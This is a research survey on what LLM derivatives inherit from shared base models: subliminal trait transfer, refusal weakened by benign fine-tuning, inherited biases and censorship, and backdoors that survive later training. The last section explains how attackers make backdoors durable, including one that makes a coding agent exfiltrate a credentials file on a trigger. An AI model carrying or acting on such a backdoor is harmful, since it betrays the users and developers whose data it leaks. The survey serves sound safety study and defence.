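A shared base model may also let traits spread between its derivatives after their release. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

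Cloud and colleagues found the effect between copies of the same model but not between independently initialised ones, and they offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small and contains the trait, and the student starts at θ₀. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

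η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument needs both models to start from θ₀. With another starting point, Δ has no particular meaning for the student.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia models with 160 million weights to test how much the starting point matters. They counted the student models that came to favour the target animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the animal's probability rose in those models.

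| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two derivatives of one base model correspond to the first row. The effect is far stronger there than in the other rows, but it still appears in them, and Tang and colleagues also found it between models with different architectures. When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number sequences, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

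The effect is also fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms it but reports that it varies by trait and was nearly absent in one model. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the adapter, disappeared under full fine-tuning, and usually needed the same system prompt in training and testing. For example, 97.9% of one student model's answers named wolves when it had the system prompt used in training, compared with 13.0% when it had no system prompt and 8.9% before any training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model, so adapters don't seem to be necessary.

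A product trained on text from another product with the same base model could pick up that product's quirks, even if the company filters the text first. Most of the evidence for this concerns preferences for animals and trees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models tend to acquire related traits in clusters, which would make the spread of quirks harder to predict.

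### Why refusal is easily lost

So far the evidence favours inheritance. The main counterexample is refusal of harmful requests, which often weakens after a little harmless fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this. The researchers made 138 derivatives of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training each derivative for 200 steps on an ordinary dataset. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

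The effect on refusal depended heavily on the type of training data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusal in all 21 derivatives of the seven main models that were trained on it with adapters. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly didn't, although the maths problems raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2. Derivatives of the same Llama 3.1 model complied with between 0.3% and 84.4% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same maths dataset in that Llama model, where Cao and colleagues saw almost none, so the training settings probably matter too. Changing the random seed also shifted compliance by up to 26 points.

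Cao and colleagues then tested whether the weakened models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a linear probe to separate the two in each original model's representations, and applied it unchanged to the derivatives. At the last token of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that precedes the answer, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others.

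Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers measured how much small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. In the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. It was also concentrated in fewer directions. They conclude that post-training teaches a narrow route from recognising harm to refusing, and that fine-tuning disrupts this route without disrupting the recognition. The two groups disagree about where this happens. Guo and colleagues emphasise the final layers, but in five of the eight models Cao and colleagues studied,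 the change was visible by halfway through the network.

The gradient account suggests why fine-tuning weakens this safeguard so easily. Instruction data contain no harmful requests, but in nearly every example the model starts to help straight away. Each example therefore trains the opening of a reply, which is also where a model refuses or complies. In the earlier formula, the gradients for "answer this recipe question" and "refuse this dangerous request" overlap heavily. A dataset of recipes does not similarly train the model to stop distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones, or to change its response to a backdoor trigger that never appears in the data.

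Products that share a base can have very different refusal rates, which limits how often they fail together. But several developers who train on similar instruction data may all weaken the same safeguard. Their products would then share a failure that the base model didn't have, although they would have inherited the safeguard's fragility from it.

### Is fine-tuning superficial?

People often say that fine-tuning is superficial, changing a model's style but not the knowledge and abilities it gained in pretraining. The results on refusal partly support this. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with a few safety examples, and starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut unsafe answers by 50% without changing any weights. Such easy recovery would be unlikely if fine-tuning had erased what the model needs to refuse.

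A superficial change inside a model can still be serious for its users, because a product that recognises a dangerous request and then helps anyway is no safer than one that doesn't recognise it. The probe results show that information about harm is still present, but not that the model uses it. Even at the end of the user's request, where the probe worked perfectly, the representations in models with weakened refusal had moved by about half the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. Just before the answer, this probe lost 28% of its separation in derivatives that kept refusing and 42% in those that didn't.

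Heavier training probably changes a model more deeply. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the main directions along which each weight matrix acts, while supervised fine-tuning rotated these directions and changed their strengths. In one model given extensive supervised training on maths and code, only 0.6% of the weights were unchanged from the base model. Changes on this scale could rewrite circuits, the groups of weights that together carry out one computation, but statistics about whole matrices don't show which circuits changed or whether the changes removed a particular flaw.

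Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples per derivative and Gupta and colleagues trained for at most 800 steps. Both are far less training than Cursor gave Composer 2, which limits how far their findings apply to the largest products. The continued pretraining of Code Llama is a closer comparison, and Llama 2 was still easy to identify as its parent. But that shows only that the weights kept a trace of Llama 2. A developer has to test for a specific flaw to know whether it survived.

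## Biases inherited from the base model

Post-training teaches a model to refuse, but many of its social biases come from the pretraining text. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the claim that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm in its task. A weaker version says only that the pretrained model mostly determines such harm. If either is right, products that share a base model will tend to disadvantage the same people. The main alternative is that a product's biases follow its fine-tuning data, so that a shared base matters less than shared data. (Whether biases also carry over when a developer only prompts the model is a separate question.)

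### Planted biases in image classifiers

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start from a linear classifier, which scores an input x by the dot product w · x. For a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ (0 or 1), the gradient is

(σ(w · xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

where σ turns a score into a probability. Each training step therefore moves w along one of the examples. Now take a direction v at right angles to all of them, such as a pattern in pixels that are blank in every training image. No step changes w · v, so the classifier responds to that pattern after fine-tuning exactly as it did before. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some such direction always exists. This is the earlier gradient argument without the side effects that are likely in a real network.

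Researchers tested whether a bias in ResNet-18, a small image network, would survive fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained the network on the result. Then they fine-tuned it on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. The fine-tuned models misclassified test images with the square added more often than models pretrained on the unaltered photographs did. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning updated every layer than when it retrained only the last one. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the original model more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on how much of the bias survived.

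A yellow square is closer to a backdoor than to a social bias, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural features. They trained one model on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, it was still highly sensitive to whether a person was present. They trained another on faces in which the men were mostly old and the women mostly young. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women didn't stop it from associating men with old age. ImageNet models in which nobody had planted a bias also kept some of their biases after fine-tuning.

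The researchers then tried to correct the planted bias by scattering yellow squares at random through the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This worked when every layer could change, but not when only the last layer could.

### Biases that follow the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, the small language model that Bommasani and colleagues also used. They fine-tuned it for two tasks: identifying which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In the second task, a biased classifier might flag harmless comments because they mention a group such as gay people.

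For the biographies, the researchers measured RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning by how strongly it associated each occupation with "she" or "he" in simple sentences. After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier recognised each occupation in she/her and he/him biographies. If bias transfers, changing the first measure should change the second. They added noise to the base model, replaced its weights with random ones, and applied an algorithm meant to remove bias from its word representations, but none of this made much difference to the second measure. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. Even after randomisation, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary pretrained model. For comments, the correlation across identity terms was 0.64.

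A regression compared the base model and the fine-tuning data as sources of bias. A 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies within an occupation in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates. Reducing the base model's pronoun bias by as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. The base model mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies. When RoBERTa's associations with a group were more negative by one standard deviation, false alarms about that group were 3.7% higher. A 10% rise in the group's toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.3% increase.

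However, another of their experiments suggests that a model does inherit associations about a group from pretraining when the fine-tuning data doesn't mention that group. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, a network that started from random weights lost the original pattern of false alarms (the correlation was 0.09), but pretrained RoBERTa kept it (0.93). RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word on the web.

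Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reducing a base model's bias before release could help reduce bias in models later fine-tuned from it.

### Correcting an inherited bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias and that it is fairly easy to correct. They trained an image network, ResNet50, to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, so that its features would be heavily gendered. For comparison, they trained three others, one each to detect hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images to detect each of 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men. Starting from the gendered network widened the gap between these rates for four attributes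 (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) but not for the other seven.

Fine-tuned models were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or was harder to see than gender. Inheritance also depended on the amount of data. The choice of starting model stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

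The researchers then tried changing the fine-tuning data. Women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the test images. They fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used pretrained image model, with different proportions:

| Women among training images with the attribute | False positive rate, women minus men | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | −27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | −5 points | 0.85 |

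AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the attribute above a random one without it. A modest change in the data therefore removed almost half of the bias without reducing accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned the whole network, and they suggest that Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic because they froze layers. Salman and colleagues also removed the bias they had planted when they fine-tuned the whole network. But the researchers in both studies knew which bias to correct, and developers often won't know this.

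### Swapping the instruction data

These studies tested classifiers, while most current products generate text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the most direct comparison of how the base model and the fine-tuning data affect text-generating models. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

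The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B (7 billion weights) and T5-11B (11 billion). OLMo is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, and used three random seeds for each combination, making 12 models. The comparison tests whether models resemble those with the same base, which would point to pretraining as the source of their biases, or those fine-tuned on the same dataset, which would point to the instruction data.

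The tests covered 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. Every case has a neutral prompt and a version with something added that might cause the bias. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks the model to choose an allocation, and the other version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the model shifts as a biased person would, a negative score means the opposite, and zero means no systematic shift. Putting a model's scores in a list gives its bias vector:

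v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

Itzhak and colleagues also made a longer version with 6,000 entries, one for each of 200 scenarios in 30 of the biases.

To see what the vectors had in common, they sorted the models into two groups, first by base model and then by instruction data, and asked which grouping fitted better. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For one model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette is

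(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is about 0 when the grouping means nothing. For reference, the researchers also grouped the models at random and with k-means, an algorithm that looks for the most natural grouping without any labels.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
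|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The distances are for the 32-bias vectors. Grouping by base model scored best or tied for best on both silhouette measures, and k-means clustering of the scenario vectors reproduced that grouping with two exceptions. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times, grouping by base model beat at least 95% of the shuffles on both kinds of vector, while grouping by instruction data reached that level only on the scenario vectors. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

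The ranking of the two causes is convincing, but the models cluster only weakly by base, with a silhouette of 0.104. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base (1.327 compared with 1.183). The random seed also shifted the scores. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the publicly released model that had the same base and instruction data. Some of that mismatch must come from the less resource-intensive training method. Two products with the same base should therefore have somewhat similar, but far from identical, cognitive biases.

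These biases were not always visible in the base model. On one test of belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, raw OLMo scored 0.04 and raw T5 scored −0.03. After their usual instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. With the datasets swapped, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. A company that tested only the raw models would have found almost no belief bias. In this case, the derivatives share a tendency to respond to instruction training in a particular way, which is different from persistence as defined earlier.

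Itzhak and colleagues used only two base models in their main experiment. These differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so any of the three could explain the grouping. They also trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. In a smaller check, they tested Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, which other developers had fully fine-tuned on one of two instruction datasets. These two bases are much closer in design, and their derivatives also grouped by base model, which makes the limits of the main experiment less worrying.

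### Reward models with the same training

A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, and developers often use one as the grader in reinforcement learning. The reward model itself usually starts from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined 10 leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest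 while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models. The difference appeared again when they trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion weights) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with size.

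Products can also share a base through their reward models. Two companies could start from different base models but train them with reward models built on a single base model, and both products might then pick up the reward models' biases.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' findings differ partly because they measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues used one test before fine-tuning (pronouns in simple sentences) and another after it (recognition of occupations). A weak link between the two could mean that bias doesn't transfer, or that the first test misses whatever the classifier relies on. Itzhak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing fine-tuned models with one another on a single set of tests.

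The type of model matters too. RoBERTa is a masked model, trained to fill in missing words. To turn it into a classifier, Steed and colleagues added a new output layer and trained it on up to 400,000 labelled examples of the same decision they later tested. With so many direct examples, the base model's associations had little effect on its predictions. An instruction-tuned model keeps its output layer from pretraining, and its fine-tuning may include few or no examples of the situations in a bias test.

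The best explanation for why some biases survive fine-tuning and others don't is probably whether the fine-tuning data address them, because this also accounts for differences within single studies. The yellow square's effect survived when the fine-tuning images didn't contain the square, but disappeared under full fine-tuning when the researchers scattered it among them at random. RoBERTa's bias against identity terms reflected the fine-tuning comments if they mentioned those terms, and its pretraining if they didn't.

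The mathematics of reinforcement learning points the same way. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Christian and colleagues give the ideal solution of this problem, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward, β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two possible answers, it follows that

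π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π_base(y₁ | x) / π_base(y₂ | x)] × exp(β(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose a base model is four times as likely to make the nurse in a story a woman as a man. If the grader scores both versions equally, the last factor is 1 and the trained model keeps the four-to-one ratio. The ratio changes only if the grader scores one version higher. Actual training only approximates this solution, and updates for other prompts can also shift the ratio, but the formula shows how a bias can persist through any amount of training that neither rewards nor penalizes it.

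Balancing the numbers may not be enough to address a bias. When Steed and colleagues equalised the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.94), whereas a similar adjustment worked well for Wang and Russakovsky. Steed and colleagues point out that equalising the pronouns leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged. A female surgeon's biography may differ from a male surgeon's in many other words, and the classifier can still learn from those.

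### Political slant

The size of a bias is how far the scores are from zero, and its pattern is which cases score higher or lower than others. A correlation between two models' scores measures only the pattern, since halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Most of the figures from Steed and colleagues are correlations. The distances between bias vectors reflect both size and pattern, so two models with the same pattern can be far apart if one has much larger biases.

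Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights and published training data. They asked the model to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries, collecting 2,160 answers to each. They then combined the answers into a stance between −1 and 1 on each of eight issues. The base model and its post-trained versions leaned the same way, for example in favour of a larger welfare state and against restrictive migration policy, and differed only in how strongly they leaned.

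The post-training data leaned the same way as the pretraining data, so either could explain this apparent inheritance. Documents that the researchers classified as left-leaning outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and 6.3 to 1 in the first post-training dataset. Nobody can separate the two causes without a dataset that leans the other way or a swap like the one Itzhak and colleagues made. A different base model might not have changed the result much. The pretraining data for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia come from separate collections, yet their stances on the eight issues correlated at 0.96 on average.

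In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, on Taiwan's sovereignty. He compared each with a community version whose makers had edited the weights to stop it refusing. He used 16 pairs of opposing statements and measured how readily the models affirmed each side. He presented each statement in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, the simplified characters used in mainland China, and English. A score of +1 means that a model always takes the side of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and −1 that it always takes the side of the People's Republic of China (PRC).

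| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The edit changed the size of the slant, shifting Qwen's scores by 0.21 to 0.35 and Bolt's only slightly, but all four models still scored much lower in simplified characters. The script made almost no difference on control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

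The makers changed the weights directly, without any training, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning. Ko also used versions compressed to about 2 bits per weight. He is a member of Taiwan's legislature and has a stake in how models describe Taiwan's status. Still, the American and Chinese models share the pattern despite having different bases, and similar web text in their training data could explain why. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, Ko found that pages mentioning Taiwan were 3.7 times as likely to use the PRC's political vocabulary if they were in simplified rather than traditional characters. The sample is not either model's actual training data.

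### Censorship and attempts to remove it

A developer can stop a model from refusing to discuss a subject without stopping it from taking a side. Ko collected 27 answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown from both the original Qwen and an edited version. The original refused in 23 of them, and the edited version in none. Yet the edited version still affirmed, with a probability of 0.77 to 0.98 depending on the script, that Taiwan is part of the PRC. It also sometimes used Chinese official terms for the events of 1989 as if they were its own.

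Censorship can also enter a model family after the base model is trained. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, either by refusing or by giving a stock answer in praise of China, although three non-Chinese models didn't flag them as harmful. They ran these prompts on six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts, and the Qwen-based ones censored barely more than the Llama-based ones. The measure counts only refusals and stock answers, so a full answer with a political slant wouldn't count as censorship.

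Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different result for one of these derivatives, the Llama model with 70 billion weights. Their automated search for topics it refused to discuss found many involving criticism of the Chinese Communist Party that the original Llama model would discuss. The two studies used different prompts and methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, whatever censorship the derivative has came from DeepSeek's training, not from Meta's base model. Companies that build on the derivative could inherit it, but those that build directly on Llama would not.

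Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests stayed about the same. Products built on unrelated base models could therefore end up with similar censorship if their developers fine-tune them on unfiltered text from the same censored model.

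Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to train censorship out of R1 using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1-1776, censored none of its answers to 10,030 test prompts. But when Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those they had managed to get from R1 itself, GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated R1-1776's more accurate only 42% of the time.

Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776 also looked free of censorship at full precision. When they stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions came back. Perplexity's training may have changed the weights so little that the coarser rounding cancelled some of the changes. A developer who tests the full-precision model but releases the 8-bit one would miss the problem.

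## Backdoors that survive later training

Biases are most likely to survive fine-tuning when the developer's data don't address them. A backdoor is an extreme case, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that the data almost certainly won't contain. Ordinary training still usually weakens a backdoor, often greatly, but may not remove it. How much survives depends partly on how much effort the attacker put in before releasing the model.

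### What makes something a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two ways of responding to an input x:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Here p_baseline is the model's normal behaviour and p_target is the behaviour the attacker wants. This condition is the main difference between a backdoor and a social bias. Ordinary tests can measure a bias because it affects ordinary inputs, but a test without the trigger measures only p_baseline. A backdoor also differs from a jailbreak, which exploits an unintended weakness, because someone has to plant it by tampering with the training data or the weights.

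The line between backdoors and other model behaviour is not sharp. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes a backdoor with no trigger word, which makes a model hostile about one famous person whenever that person is the subject. It looks just like a bias, except that somebody trained the model to have it. The blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that models also have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish. An inspector who looks for any behaviour that depends on a phrase will find far too many, and needs some idea of which would be harmful.

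Fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor's hidden behaviour, without any trigger in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an example from Gloaguen and colleagues. A base model with this kind of backdoor could pass every test until a developer fine-tuned it.

### Why clean training may not remove it

If none of the developer's examples contains the trigger, the loss does not directly make the malicious response less likely. Training can still damage the backdoor as a side effect. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that updates for the clean task can overwrite the link between trigger and response, and that training on new subjects can shift the internal representations the link depends on.

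Zhan and colleagues turn this into a prediction. They define the backdoor loss as

L_bd = −log p(malicious response | input with trigger)

averaged over examples, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Let G_bd be the gradient of this loss and G_cl the gradient of the developer's own loss on clean data. By the earlier formula for the side effects of fine-tuning, one clean training step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by

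ΔL_bd ≈ −η G_bd · G_cl

If the dot product of the backdoor and clean-task gradients is negative, each clean training step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens it, while a positive dot product means each step strengthens it, even though the developer has never seen the trigger. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts with a lower loss or if its gradient points in a similar direction to the clean task's.

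Zhan and colleagues measured a negative dot product for ordinary backdoors in each of three models, which correctly predicts that clean training will erode them. They also compared variants of a backdoored model. Among variants with roughly equal gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. Better-aligned backdoors of similar strength generally survived better, though not at every step.

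The approximation describes only one small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps. Results from Cui and colleagues also suggest caution about relying on the sign alone. They measured a similarity of +0.20 between the gradients for an ordinary backdoor and for its clean task, yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% during clean fine-tuning. They took gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer, not its weights, so this result doesn't strictly contradict the formula.

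### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested three models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight model is the Qwen model whose backdoor fell from 100% to 20%. All three models wrote and ran code as agents. The backdoor made an agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when the agent read a particular comment. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for and which agent software the developer would use, but had no access to the developer's data.

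The researchers then acted as the unsuspecting developer, running 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on records of successful coding work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. The table gives the share of 100 triggered contexts in which the agent issued the malicious command. The last two columns are for a version of the backdoor that the attacker had prepared for later training.

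| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

With 100 contexts, a change of one or two points could easily be chance, and the true rate behind the 7% could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Even so, fine-tuning clearly removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. After reinforcement learning, no agent issued the command in any of 100 matching contexts that lacked the trigger.

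Reinforcement learning made so little difference partly because the reward depended only on completing tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored 7-billion-weight agent on 200 clean customer-service tasks. Its success rate on the tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, so the malicious behaviour never reduced the agent's reward. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked a customer's data and still finished the task would have received the full reward.

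Another likely reason is that Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement learning was light, with a hundredth of the learning rate and a twentieth of the steps of their fine-tuning. Their result is therefore weak evidence about products such as Composer 2, which went through reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, reinforcement learning appeared to strengthen one ordinary backdoor. Its success rate on the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues can't explain the increase and don't know whether it would happen again.

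### How much the survival rate varies

More clean training can help, but its effect may depend on the data. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on the same data for another 3,100 steps, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 steps on new data reduced it to 2%. The new data were failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the original data were all successes, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. Still, repeating examples a model has already learned would plausibly have little effect, since their gradients are small.

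An earlier version of the experiment allowed some overlap between the data sets used to plant the backdoor, test it and train it away. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on the 7-billion-weight model and 49% on the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. So no single survival rate from these experiments is a good estimate for another product.

The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard coding problems before the researchers planted the backdoor, but only 20 afterward. A developer who ran that benchmark would probably have rejected the model. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can persist in a model of this size, but not that this one would have gone unnoticed.

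Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors faded much less. They started with agents whose earlier training data was 25% or 50% malicious, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% in customer-service tasks and at 100% in web browsing. The clean web-browsing examples came from the same dataset as the backdoor, with the malicious examples removed, which should have given clean training a good chance of overriding the backdoor.

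These results may differ from Zhan and colleagues' because the original backdoors differed in strength, which the first-order analysis predicts will matter. The amount of clean training could also explain part of the difference. Boisvert and colleagues used at most 5,000 clean examples for customer service, most of them unrelated to the airline tasks in the test. Zhan and colleagues' developer trained on eight examples in each of 3,000 steps, all from the field they tested the agent in.

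### Attackers who plan for later training

For the prepared backdoors in the table, the attacker modifies the model before release in anticipation of the developer's training. On the 7-billion-weight model, this raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 76%, measured after all the developer's training. The developer would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor, because the prepared and ordinary versions solved the same number of coding problems at that point. The increase in attack success was smaller on the other two models.

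Cui and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't know what tasks users will train for. They simulated a user who fine-tuned the model first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while one designed to survive later training kept over 99%. They also found that techniques for preventing a model from forgetting its earlier skills, such as mixing old examples into the new data, tended to preserve the backdoor too. Developers have good reason to use these techniques, since they chose the base model for its skills.

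In the earlier version of the experiment, Zhan and colleagues tried Cui and colleagues' method on their own 7-billion-weight coding agent. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for Zhan and colleagues' method. A backdoor that is nearly permanent in one setting can lose about half its effect in another.

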